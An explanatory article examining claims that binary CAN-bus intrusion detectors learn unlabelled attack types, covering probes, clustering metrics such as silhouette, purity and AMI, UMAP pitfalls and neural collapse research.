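# Do a binary classifier's embeddings reveal unlabelled attack types? Testing the claim and reading UMAP plots

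## What is claimed when a two-label detector is said to recognise attack types?

A binary classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into two groups. In computer security the groups are usually "attack" and "normal", and the program serves as an intrusion detector, which monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when something looks hostile. There are many types of attack, but the detector is trained without being given their names. Some researchers have nevertheless concluded, usually from a plot, that it learns to distinguish the types internally.

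One such picture comes from car security. *Multi-Stage Knowledge-Distilled VGAE and GAT for Robust Controller-Area-Network Intrusion Detection* (Frenken, Bhatti and colleagues, August 2025) describes a neural network trained on traffic recorded from cars' internal networks, using only the labels "attack" and "normal". Two side-by-side plots show the traffic before and after the model processes it. The attack types form only loose groups in the left plot, but each of four attack types has its own cluster in the right plot. The paper calls this an "emergent multi-class structure".

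### The detector and its embeddings

A neural network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a two-label detector, the last layer produces a score that determines the label. Researchers usually call the list that the second-to-last (penultimate) layer passes to the last layer the network's embedding of the input. If h is the embedding, the score is a weighted sum, w · h + b, and training sets the weights w and the offset b along with all the weights in the earlier layers.

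Binary supervision means training with only two labels. "Attack" is then a coarse label, because it merges several subclasses, the attack types, whose labels the network never sees. In the formula for the score, only the position of h along the direction w affects the verdict. An embedding of 64 numbers has 63 further directions, and the attack types could lie far apart or close together in those without changing any score. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, penalises the network for giving the correct label a low probability. According to *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), it pushes the last layer towards a representation in which a flat boundary can separate the labelled classes. It does not directly constrain how subclasses are arranged within those classes.

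The traffic in this case runs over the CAN bus (controller area network), through which a car's electronic control units exchange messages. *KD-GAT* (Frenken, Bhatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the bus works and why it is vulnerable. Each unit broadcasts short messages, and the other units use the identifier on each message to pick out the ones they need. The protocol's designers, working in the mid-1980s, assumed a closed system and paid little attention to encryption or authentication, so the protocol has no way to flag a forged message. Diagnostic sockets, Wi-Fi and cellular links have since opened the system to outsiders.

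The plots show four types of attack. A denial-of-service (DoS) attack floods the bus with messages, and a fuzzy attack sends random ones. The gear and RPM attacks forge the messages that report the gear and the engine speed. The detector takes in a window of 100 consecutive messages at a time, arranged as a graph. A window counts as an attack if it contains at least one attack message.

An embedding has too many numbers to draw directly, so the team used UMAP. This method finds which points are near neighbours in the full space, then places dots on a flat page so that neighbours stay close. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (2024) describes this more technically as a search for a low-dimensional representation with "an equivalent fuzzy topological structure".

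### The argument from two plots

Frenken and colleagues argue in a few sentences that their network learned to separate attack types without being given information about them. They sampled a tenth of the windows in a public dataset and applied UMAP to the input and to the embeddings from the penultimate layer. They reason that the network cannot have copied the grouping from its labels, because it had no information about attack types during training. The input does not seem to supply the grouping either, since UMAP finds little of it there. The embeddings are what the trained network computes from that input, so, on their argument, the network must have produced the clusters. Since training did not reward it for distinguishing a flood from a forged gear reading, it must have picked up the difference as a by-product of learning what attacks look like.

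The left-hand plot matters because the embeddings alone would not show whether the network separated the four types or whether they were far apart from the start. Frenken and colleagues say the separation is "absent in raw features". They then conclude more broadly that the model "captures high-level semantic patterns in CAN traffic" and "generalizes across attack categories".

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. The text describes the left-hand plot as processed graph data, while the caption describes it as sampled CAN messages, and a single message is a different object from a window of a hundred. The network's architecture also contributes to the difference between the plots, since it would transform the input even with random weights. Frenken and colleagues offer no further evidence for the clusters. They did not fit a classifier to the embeddings, score the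 clustering or plot embeddings from an untrained network. An undated later draft from the same group, *Adaptive Fusion of Graph-Based Ensembles for Automotive Intrusion Detection*, repeats the claim almost word for word.

Earlier papers report similar observations. Fettaya and Mansour (2020), in *Detecting malicious PDF using CNN*, trained a network to tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones and concluded that it could also distinguish families of malware. *Efficient Malware Analysis Using Metric Embeddings* (2022) reports that many malware families formed distinct clusters in a plot, even though training used no family labels. The second example is less clear-cut because the training objective also included a term that drew groups of similar samples together.

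### Why the claim is attractive

Someone who receives an alarm labelled only "attack" still has to work out how to respond. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in factories and utilities. A sudden spike from a slammed valve may call for an immediate safety shutdown, and a slow drift in a sensor for recalibration over several hours, but a two-label detector gives the same signal for both. The paper's experiments also suggest that identifying the kind of behaviour is much harder than detecting an attack. On SWaT, a set of recordings from a water-treatment testbed, a standard classifier had an F1 score (a measure that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms) of 85.44% when separating attacks from normal operation. The score fell to 37.84% when it had to name the kind of behaviour, even though it was trained on labels for each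 kind. Those labels came from formulas applied to the signals and describe behaviours such as drift or repetition, so they are only a proxy for attack types. Still, a detector that could sort its own alarms after training on only two labels would be useful.

Such a detector would also save people from having to label attack types. Fettaya and Mansour turned to clustering partly because antivirus companies name malware families inconsistently, which makes reliable family labels hard to obtain. They expected the approach to save analysts significant time.

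The claim is also attractive because it offers a way to spot new types of attack, which no one can fully catalogue in advance. The draft on adaptive fusion treats missing unfamiliar attacks as the main operational risk for an intrusion detector. If the embedding gives each known type its own region, a new type might appear as a new region, and an analyst could notice it before it had a name.

The claim also matters for trust. The same draft argues that operators of safety-critical systems reject accurate models whose decisions they cannot check. Frenken and colleagues put their two plots in a section on explainability, where clusters that match known attack types are useful because they suggest that the network has divided up the traffic much as an engineer would.

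### Four claims in one

These uses do not all depend on the same claim. "The detector has learned the attack types" combines four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The weakest claim is that the attack type can be decoded from the embedding. To test it, a researcher freezes the network, collects embeddings of windows whose type is known, and fits a simple classifier to them. A linear classifier used this way is called a linear probe, and if it correctly predicts the types of new windows, the type is linearly decodable. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) distinguishes decodability from encoding. An embedding encodes the type if it contains any information about it, whereas decodability is always relative to a particular family of classifiers and a tolerated error. A classifier that can draw curved boundaries may recover a type that a linear probe misses.

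Decodability also doesn't show that the detector uses the type. The same work proves that a reader can recover a property perfectly from a representation even when changing the property would not change the classifier's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the insides of networks, explains that this can happen because activations may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

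A stronger claim is that the types form separate clusters, meaning dense groups with sparse space between them. A probe cannot establish this, because its labels let it draw a boundary through an evenly filled region. *An unsupervised tour* makes this point about linear probes in general. The difference matters for sorting alarms. If the types cluster, an algorithm can find the groups without labels, and an analyst can name each one after looking at a few members. If the types are decodable but do not cluster, someone must first label examples of every type, which the detector was supposed to make unnecessary.

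The claim that training produced the grouping is separate, because types can be decodable and clusters visible without training. The grouping may already be present in the input, or it may come from the architecture, since a network with random weights still mixes and stretches its input, which sometimes helps. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) built simulated data from two hidden coordinates and tried to recover them from a trained and an untrained network. Once the networks were about a hundred units wide, a linear readout worked almost perfectly on both. The coordinates were continuous, so the result does not carry over directly to attack classes, but it does show that a successful readout is weak evidence of learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that other tools, including some causal analyses,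 can also yield plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks.

A physics experiment comes closer to the set-up of the car detector. In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell protons from alpha particles. They then fitted new classifiers to the frozen embeddings to also separate protons of two different energies, which the training labels had merged. They ran the same kind of test on untrained networks and found that the random embeddings from one of the two architectures were already highly informative on several tasks.

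Even where learning did produce the clusters, the model need not have learned them from the two labels. In *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection*, Mallat, Panariello and colleagues (2026) examined WavLM, a speech model trained without labels for genuine and fake speech. In a plot of its sixth layer made with t-SNE, an older relative of UMAP, the methods of faking speech formed discrete clusters. At the eleventh layer they formed a continuous arc, yet a linear classifier was best at telling genuine speech from fake when it used that layer. The clearest clusters by attack type and the best detection therefore occurred at different depths. This is only one model, and the clusters were again judged by looking at a plot, but the example makes it hard to treat clusters as a natural consequence of learning to detect.

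The remaining claim, and the most ambitious, is that the structure is meaningful and extends to attacks the model never met. To be meaningful, the clusters must reflect how the attacks work rather than accidents of data collection. Words like "semantic" presuppose this. "Generalizes across attack categories" could mean only that a single detector handles all four types without separate labels, which a high detection score would be enough to show. It could also mean that the structure holds for types outside the training data, which is the reading that matters for new attacks. The plots cannot test this because the training data contained all four types under the common label. In a table in the later draft, a newer version of the network caught a 0.998 share of attack windows for known attacks and 0.52 for unknown attacks on the same vehicle. These figures show that success on familiar types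 is a poor guide to success on unfamiliar ones, but they measure only detection. A detector could in principle miss half of the unfamiliar windows and still place them in a region of their own.

### An invented detector

A made-up case shows how much the four claims can differ. Suppose an engineer records ten minutes of attacks on one car, three of flooding followed by seven of spoofing, and cuts the recording into 100 windows per minute. The input for each window accidentally includes the time on the recording clock. The detector's embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for every attack window and 0 for every normal window, and it alone determines the classification. The second is the clock time, which a fixed connection copies from the input, bypassing all the trained layers.

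This detector makes no mistakes on the recording, and the attack type can be decoded perfectly from its embeddings. Labelling every attack window before minute three "flooding" and every later one "spoofing" gives the correct type for all 1,000. The detector does not use this distinction, since its verdict would be the same whatever the clock showed.

However, the attack windows do not form clusters. They lie evenly along a line from minute zero to minute ten, with no gap at minute three. If the engineer used k-means, a common clustering method, to find two groups, it would split the line in the middle and group 200 spoofing windows with the flooding windows. The time information does not come from training either, because the clock time was already in the input and the fixed connection would pass it on just as well in a network with random weights.

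The clock also has nothing to do with how flooding or spoofing works. If the engineer records a second session in the opposite order, with seven minutes of spoofing and then three of flooding, the rule mislabels 600 of the 1,000 windows. If someone tries a new kind of attack in minute two, the rule will label it flooding.

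## How is separation between unlabelled classes measured?

The invented detector was easy to judge because its embedding had only two numbers. Nobody can see whether attack types are separated by looking at 64 numbers, so researchers measure separation in the full embedding. All of these measurements need windows whose attack type is known, but researchers use the type labels only for scoring.

The scoring should use only attack windows. The detector was trained to separate attacks from normal traffic, so a score that includes normal windows partly measures that separation. Suppose a test set holds 900 normal windows and 25 windows of each of four attack types. A classifier that recognises all the normal traffic and labels every attack "DoS" gets 925 of the 1,000 windows right, but its accuracy on the attacks is 25%, no better than guessing. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*,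 Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained image classifiers on broad categories, then looked for finer categories by clustering separately within each broad one.

Scores from a single trained network are enough to test whether the attack types are decodable and whether they cluster. Testing whether training produced the structure also requires the same scores for the raw features and an untrained network. Testing the claim about new attacks requires scores for attack types left out of training.

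### Probes and neighbours

A linear probe for four attack types has a separate list of weights v and offset c for each type. It computes v · h + c for each type, where h is the embedding, and predicts the type with the highest result. Researchers must test the probe on windows it was not trained on, because a linear rule on 64 numbers can perfectly fit almost any two-way labelling of 65 windows, even a random one.

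A probe can classify the types perfectly even when they do not form clusters. Suppose one of the embedding's 64 numbers is 0 for gear attacks and 1 for RPM attacks, while the other 63 vary independently of the type, each following a normal distribution with variance 1. A probe that uses only the first number makes no mistakes. But the average squared distance between two windows is 126 if they share a type and 127 if they do not, so a method that groups windows by distance can barely tell the types apart.

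Nearest-neighbour accuracy does depend on distance. For each window, the researcher finds the k closest windows in the embedding, predicts the most common type among them, and counts how often the prediction is right. *Manifold Learning for Personalized and Label-Free Detection of Cardiac Arrhythmias* (2025) uses this test to check whether samples with the same label lie close together and away from others. *Visual Cluster Separation Using High-Dimensional Sharpened Dimensionality Reduction* (2021) defines a related score, the neighbourhood hit, as the proportion of a point's k nearest neighbours that share its label, averaged over all points. In the gear and RPM example, both scores would be close to the 50% expected from guessing.

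A high neighbour score supports decodability, this time by a rule that can follow curved boundaries. It also shows that the types occupy different neighbourhoods, but not that there is any space between them. For example, the invented detector's 1,000 attack windows form a line with no gap. With ten neighbours per window, only the five windows on either side of minute three, where flooding changes to spoofing, have any neighbours of the wrong type. Only 30 of the 10,000 neighbour relations link different types, so the neighbourhood hit is 0.997.

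### The silhouette score

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed a score for how compact and well separated groups are. For one window, let a be its average distance to the other windows in its own group. Then take its average distance to the windows of each other group, and let b be the smallest of these averages. The silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

If a window's average distance is 0.2 to its own type and 1.0 to the nearest other type, its silhouette is (1.0 − 0.2) / 1.0 = 0.8. If the two distances were swapped, the silhouette would be −0.8, and the window would lie much closer to another type than to its own. A value near 0 means the window is about equally far from both. A dataset's score is the average over its windows.

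When the groups are the true attack types, a silhouette near 1 is good evidence that each type forms a compact cluster. Middling values are harder to interpret, because the score compares average distances and does not check whether the space between groups is empty. The invented detector's average is about 0.54 because most windows lie well inside their own stretch of the line. Density-based methods such as DBSCAN come closer to checking for empty space, since they link nearby points and start a new group only across a sparse region. With a suitable distance threshold, DBSCAN would return the whole line as one group.

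The silhouette can also be too low. *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering* (2025) notes that a sensible grouping can produce negative values when the clusters have different diameters or are strongly elongated. This could easily matter for attack data, because flooding windows might form a tight cluster while windows of random messages spread widely. Large groups also dominate the average, a bias that *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025) describes for clusters in networks of linked nodes. A researcher can reduce this bias by reporting the average for each type separately.

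A higher silhouette in the embedding than in the raw features of a traffic window is weak evidence that the network separated the types, unless the researcher uses an adjusted score, because the two spaces rarely have the same number of dimensions. Rousseeuw noted that multiplying all distances by a constant leaves the silhouette unchanged but adding a constant does not. Adding 1 to both distances in the example gives a = 1.2 and b = 2.0, and the silhouette falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Adding dimensions has a similar effect, because the average distance rises while the variation around it stays roughly constant. Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues, in *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets*, therefore consider ordinary silhouettes unsuitable for comparing datasets of different size or dimension, and they developed an adjusted version.

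### Clustering, purity and AMI

The most direct test of the clustering claim is to cluster the attack embeddings without using labels, then compare the clusters with the true attack types. In the hypothetical example below, an algorithm has divided 1,000 attack windows, of which only 20 are RPM attacks, into four clusters.

| Attack type | Cluster A | Cluster B | Cluster C | Cluster D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
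| DoS | 240 | 160 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Fuzzy | 0 | 0 | 290 | 10 | 300 |
| Gear | 0 | 0 | 10 | 270 | 280 |
| RPM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Purity is the fraction of windows that belong to the most common type in their cluster. That type is DoS in clusters A and B, fuzzy in C and gear in D. The matching windows total 240 + 160 + 290 + 270 = 960 out of 1,000, so purity is 0.96.

That figure does not show that every RPM attack is named incorrectly, because all of them sit in the gear cluster. Balanced accuracy reveals this by averaging the share of correctly named windows across the four types. The shares are 100% for DoS, 96.7% for fuzzy, 96.4% for gear and 0% for RPM, which gives a balanced accuracy of 73%. The same correction applies to probes. A probe that never predicted RPM but made no other mistakes would have 98% accuracy on these windows and a balanced accuracy of 75%.

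Purity also doesn't penalise splitting DoS into two clusters. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (Fränti, 2026) describes an alternative called clustering accuracy, which pairs each cluster with a different type so that as many items as possible match. Cluster A is paired with DoS, so cluster B can't be, and the score is 0.80. Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters. It reaches 1 if every item has its own cluster, as the online textbook from Stanford's natural language processing group explains.

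Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this. It starts from entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of windows in each group. Entropy is 0 if all the windows are in one group and grows as they spread over more. The mutual information, MI, is the amount by which knowing a window's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its type. Even a random clustering will have some mutual information with the types, and more of it if there are many clusters. *FastAMI* (2023) explains that the correction uses the average that would result from shuffling the windows among the clusters while keeping the number and size of the clusters fixed. If E is that average, then in the version that Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, use,

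AMI = (MI − E) / (½(H(types) + H(clusters)) − E).

AMI is 1 if the clusters match the types exactly and averages 0 for random clusters. In the example, H(types) is 1.16, H(clusters) is 1.36, MI is 1.00 and E is about 0.005, so AMI is about 0.79.

Romano and colleagues recommend AMI when the true classes differ in size and some are small, as is often the case with attack types. But AMI still gives a rare type little weight. If the 20 RPM windows formed their own fifth cluster, balanced accuracy would rise from 0.73 to 0.98, but AMI would rise only from 0.79 to about 0.83. A paper that claims one cluster per attack type should therefore report the full table, or at least the result for each type, alongside the AMI.

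### Classes are not clusters

AMI can be low even when the embedding has clusters. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023), in *Classes are not Clusters*, point out that labels can come from a source unrelated to the layout of the data. One class may then fall into several clusters, and several classes may share one. In a dataset that *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) examines, the class labelled "abnormal" splits into separate dense regions.

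Attack types are named for what the attacker does, and the traffic need not divide in the same way. The gear and RPM attacks both forge a reading but imitate different messages, so a network might group them together. It might also split the DoS windows by what the car was doing when the flood began. Either outcome would lower the AMI, even if the clusters were sharp. A researcher can check for this by recomputing the silhouette with the algorithm's clusters as the groups. If that silhouette is high and the AMI is low, the embedding probably has clear groups that don't match the named types.

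The opposite mismatch, in which types are easy to classify but do not cluster, is common enough to appear in ordinary data. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues note that separable classes can be adjacent, with no empty space between them. Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues used 96 labelled datasets to test how well classifier accuracy predicts clustering. They ran nine clustering methods on each dataset and took the best match with the labels as an estimate of how well its classes cluster. They ranked the datasets by this estimate and compared the ranking with those from other measures, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

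With AMI as the score for the match, the correlation was between 0.41 and 0.54 for individual classifiers, hardly better at 0.56 for the ordinary silhouette, and 0.90 for the adjusted silhouette. The estimate came from clustering methods, which probably favours measures based on distance, and the datasets were general benchmarks, not embeddings from a detector. But the result for classifiers is plausible, since the strongest ones succeed on most datasets whether or not the classes are far apart.

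### Scores computed on the plot

Some papers compute a silhouette or run a clustering algorithm on the two coordinates that UMAP produces. This measures separation in the two-dimensional picture, not in the original embedding. The two are easy to confuse because many papers on visualisation call the picture itself an "embedding". *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (2026), for example, computes its silhouette from distances in the picture because the purpose is to grade the picture. *Manifold Learning for Personalized and Label-Free Detection of Cardiac Arrhythmias* also applies its clustering and its silhouette to a two-dimensional map.

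*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that such a score can be completely uninformative about the strength of the clusters in the data. For data divided into two equal halves, it shows that datasets with silhouettes arbitrarily close to 0 can share a t-SNE plot whose silhouette is exactly 1. The proof does not cover UMAP, but the objection to scoring the plot still applies. Any method that projects many dimensions onto two must change some distances, and a score computed on the plot cannot distinguish those changes from the structure of the data. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues add that judging a plot by how well it separates the labels favours methods that exaggerate the separation. Their measures compare the separation of each pair of classes before and after projection.

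van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, offer a way to check what UMAP had to work with. UMAP gives each link between near neighbours a strength before it draws anything. For each point, they divide the total strength of its links to points with the same label by the total strength of all its links. A low value for the attack types would mean that the neighbour links already mix them, so a plot that showed them neatly apart would deserve suspicion.

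### Choosing the number of clusters and repeating the training

Many clustering algorithms require the number of groups as an input and, as Rousseeuw warned, will return that many whatever the data look like. Setting the number to four because the dataset has four attack types uses information that an analyst facing unknown attacks would not have. This is a fair test of whether the known types match the clusters, but it does not show that someone could have discovered how many types there were.

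Rousseeuw suggested trying several numbers of clusters and keeping the one with the highest average silhouette. This needs no labels, but a single odd window could determine the result. In one of his examples, seven identical points and one distant outlier have an average silhouette of 0.88 when divided into two clusters. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* also reports that the method finds too few clusters when the clusters are only weakly or moderately separated.

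Nguyen and Kornblith varied the number of clusters from one to ten times the true number of subclasses, to allow for finer structure than the labels recorded. A range like this is most informative when the report gives both purity and AMI, because extra clusters affect them differently. If an algorithm split each of four equally common types in half, purity would be 1 but AMI would be only about 0.8. If AMI falls while purity stays high, this suggests that the algorithm is subdividing the types without mixing them.

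The scores also depend on chance. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, both set by a number called the seed, so two networks trained the same way apart from the seed can arrange their embeddings differently. Researchers should train several networks with different seeds and report the average and spread of each measurement, to show how much the scores vary by chance. K-means adds its own randomness. Nguyen and Kornblith instead chose a form of agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups and always gives the same result for the same embeddings.

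A stable AMI does not guarantee stable clusters. Suppose four attack types are equally common. One network merges gear with RPM but separates DoS from fuzzy, and another does the reverse. Both have the same AMI, but an analyst would draw different conclusions from them. To detect such differences, Nguyen and Kornblith compared the clusters from different training runs directly. They used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two clusterings agree on whether a pair of points belongs together, corrected for chance. They found that runs with very similar AMI often assigned the images to clusters quite differently.

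## Do networks trained on coarse labels keep the finer classes apart?

Neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, is the main reason to expect that networks trained on coarse labels do not keep the finer classes apart. When the three researchers continued training image classifiers that no longer made errors on the training data, the embeddings of images with the same label converged towards a single point. In a two-label detector, complete collapse would leave one point for normal traffic and one for attacks. A flood and a forged gear reading would then have identical embeddings, and no probe or clustering method could tell them apart.

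Networks often keep unlabelled classes apart, and some do so even when their embeddings look collapsed. Whether they do depends largely on how different the merged classes are, but also on the architecture and training.

### How far embeddings collapse

The usual measure of collapse, NC1, compares the scatter within labels with the scatter between them. Let W be the average squared distance between an embedding and the average embedding for its label. Let B be the average squared distance between those label averages and the overall average. In the version that Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, use,

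NC1 = W / B.

It is 0 if every embedding sits exactly on its label's average.

Other papers use (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺), where C is the number of labels, the matrices Σ_W and Σ_B record the scatter in every direction, and the plus sign marks a kind of inverse. This measure counts scatter only in directions along which the label averages differ. With two labels, the only such direction is the line between the two averages. A detector could therefore score 0 even if its attack types lay far apart in all the other directions, so W / B is safer for binary supervision.

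Súkeník and colleagues give a strong theoretical reason to expect collapse. They prove that when ResNets and transformers, two kinds of network, are trained with cross-entropy or squared error plus a penalty on large weights, the weights with the lowest possible training loss produce nearly collapsed embeddings. The remaining scatter shrinks as the network gains layers. The proof assumes very little about the data, so it also covers labels that group very different things together.

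The two-label case shows why. These networks rescale every embedding to a fixed length before the last layer. The score is w · h + b, so an attack window scores highest when its embedding h points in the same direction as w. The best position is therefore the same for every attack window, whatever its type. Without the penalty on weights, the network could lengthen w to make up for any score lost when h leans to one side.

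But a small lean reduces w · h only slightly. For embeddings of 64 numbers, the fixed length in this proof is 8. An embedding that lies 0.8 to the side of w still keeps 99.5% of the maximum value of w · h, so two attack types could lean that far in opposite directions and end up 1.6 apart.

The theorem also describes the best possible weights, which training may never reach, and assumes that every label has the same number of examples, which is unusual in attack data. Ordinary training often stops well short of collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is around 0.0001 on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. *The Sign Code* (2026) reports ratios above 1 for most of its simple networks after 80 passes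 through a set of house-number photos. According to *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), standard cross-entropy training leaves considerable variation within classes.

If difficulty is what matters, an intrusion detector that almost never errs on its training data is probably closer to the MNIST end. Its test data may behave differently. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites one study that concluded collapse occurs only on training data and another that found it extends to test data and even to new classes. A paper that plots embeddings should therefore state whether they come from training or test windows.

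### What survives in a collapsed embedding

A low NC1 does not establish that a network has suppressed all information about an example except its class. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes collapse that way, which would be true of complete collapse. Suppose half of a detector's windows are normal, with embeddings at (−1, 0), and the other half are attacks, split equally between DoS windows around (1, 0.01) and fuzzy windows around (1, −0.01). If two windows of the same type are on average 0.001 apart, NC1 is about 0.00005, which looks like near-total collapse. But the two attack types are 0.02 apart, 20 times the distance within a type, so the silhouette for the attack types is about 0.95.

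NC1 compares the spread of the attacks with their distance from normal traffic, whereas this silhouette depends only on the relative distances among the attacks. The same embeddings can therefore have an NC1 near 0 and a silhouette near 1.

Yang and colleagues found this combination in real networks. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, into five by pairing classes with little in common, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on the merged labels until it made no errors on the training photos. Their measurements confirmed that the embeddings had collapsed towards five points.

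They then tried to recover the ten original classes. For each merged label, they used t-SNE to reduce the embeddings of its training photos to two dimensions, then k-means to split them into two clusters. They trained a linear probe on the full embeddings, using the ten resulting clusters as labels, and tested it on new photos. Since the clusters had no names, they tried the possible matches between clusters and classes and reported the best result.

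The probe classified more than 93% of the test photos correctly, which is close to the accuracy of a probe trained on the true labels and of the same network trained on all ten classes from the start. A perfect five-label classifier that guessed between the two classes in each pair would have scored about 50%.

t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, but that cannot explain this result. If it had invented groups unrelated to the original classes, the probe would have learned the wrong distinctions and failed the test. The procedure did rely on knowing in advance that each label contained two classes.

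Yang and colleagues also measured the average squared distance between every pair of original classes throughout training. Photos of the same original class drew together first, and photos from merged classes drew together later. At the end of training, two dog photos were still closer on average than a dog photo and an airplane photo. The finer clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data, so stopping training too early does not explain them.

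The result did not hold for every architecture. DenseNet, another image network, behaved like ResNet-18, but VGG, an older design, collapsed without separating the original classes at any stage the team examined, and they could not explain why. Nguyen and Kornblith did find subclass clusters in a similar VGG network, and the clusters matched the true subclasses best one layer before the penultimate layer. Yang and colleagues examined only the penultimate layer, so they may have looked too late in the network. Either way, findings from image networks need checking before anyone applies them to a graph network that processes car traffic.

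*BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports that, in a model trained on images of organisms paired with their taxonomic names, variation within a species lies at right angles to the differences between species. In a two-label detector, finer information might similarly survive in directions that do not affect the score. The comparison is loose, because names arranged in a taxonomy give the model much richer training targets than two labels do.

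Yang and colleagues also proved that a small network trained on two labels can separate subclasses. The inputs come from four Gaussian clusters, which are round clouds of points. Their centres are equally far from the origin and lie in perpendicular directions. Each label covers two clusters. The network has one hidden layer, whose values are the embedding. After a set number of training steps, two points from the same cluster very probably have much closer embeddings than two points from different clusters with the same label. This happens because training makes the hidden values depend more strongly on the cluster centres than on the random deviations of individual points.

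The theorem covers a favourable case, in which the clouds are already distinct in the input and their centres are orthogonal. It also needs far more input dimensions than examples. In the paper's sample setting, a million input dimensions would correspond to only about 80 examples. The theorem describes the network after a limited amount of training, so it does not rule out the clouds collapsing together later.

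### How alike the merged classes are

Networks seem to separate merged classes better when the classes look different, as airplanes and dogs do. Yang and colleagues repeated their experiment with CIFAR-100, whose classes come in 20 official groups of five similar things. The network separated only some of the classes within a group. Bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, though both were apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped. When the team merged the 100 classes at random, the network kept them apart much better.

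Those comparisons rest on t-SNE plots, but Nguyen and Kornblith measured the same effect in the full embeddings. They grouped ImageNet classes into 13 broad categories of four classes each, such as birds, furniture and wheeled vehicles. With this natural grouping, the clusters barely matched the true subclasses. Their purity in a VGG network was 0.37, and the lowest possible value for four equally common subclasses is 0.25. Two other natural groupings gave 0.36 and 0.38.

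They then reassigned the same classes to the 13 labels at random, so that one label might cover a bird, a chair and a truck. AMI, which had been low but above zero, rose substantially in both VGG and ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18. The increase was usually largest near the end of the network. Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that when the classes under a label share few visual features, the simplest way to predict the label may be to learn separate features for each class.

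ResNet-50 separated the finer classes better when trained on the shuffled categories, but it identified those categories less accurately (88.3%) than the natural ones (92.2%). High accuracy on the coarse labels is therefore no evidence that a network has separated the classes within them.

Shuffling also made the clusters from the last few layers, where AMI rose, much more consistent between training runs. If an attack detector's clusters changed with the seed, that would suggest that the structure behind them is weak and that the grouping in any one run arose by chance.

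Nguyen and Kornblith also found that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, reached a lower maximum AMI than ResNet-50 on both versions of the 13-category task. The transformers also did worse on the labelled task, so the architecture may not be the only cause.

Research from 2025 and 2026 largely supports the importance of similarity but adds a complication. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) found that networks trained on fine labels learned broad distinctions, such as animals against objects, well before narrow ones. This fits the earlier results. A network picks up the differences between dogs and airplanes early, but it may need labels for bicycles and motorcycles to learn to separate them.

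However, even very different classes may share a feature that is enough to predict the label. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of dividing cats, dogs, cars and trucks between two labels. A network can separate animals from vehicles by detecting paws or wheels, without distinguishing cats from dogs. It does have to distinguish them if cats and trucks share one label and dogs and cars share the other.

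For each division, they trained some networks on the two coarse labels and others on all four classes, then tested both on the two-label task. Training on four classes never helped with animals against vehicles, but consistently helped with the mixed division. They attribute this to what they call boundary redundancy, the extent to which the boundaries between the finer classes are unnecessary for the coarse task. They found no general way to measure it, but used the accuracy of a simple linear classifier on the coarse task as a rough guide. The higher that accuracy was, the less the finer labels tended to help.

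These experiments measured accuracy and did not examine how the two-label networks arranged the finer classes. They do suggest a useful check for attack data, which is whether a linear classifier can separate attacks from normal traffic using the raw features. If it can, training on the two labels does little to make a network learn what distinguishes one attack from another. *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* (2025) merges classes into two labels and then looks for the original classes in maps of which parts of the input influenced the network. Its related suggestion is to place similar classes under opposite labels, so that the network has to learn the subtle differences between them.

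The choice of coarse labels can also affect structure not directly connected to them. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet photos with between 2 and 64 labels. A network trained on eight labels placed animals, food and vehicles in distinct regions, although none of these was a training label. Its embeddings also matched people's judgments of object similarity more closely than the embeddings of a network trained on 1,000 classes did.

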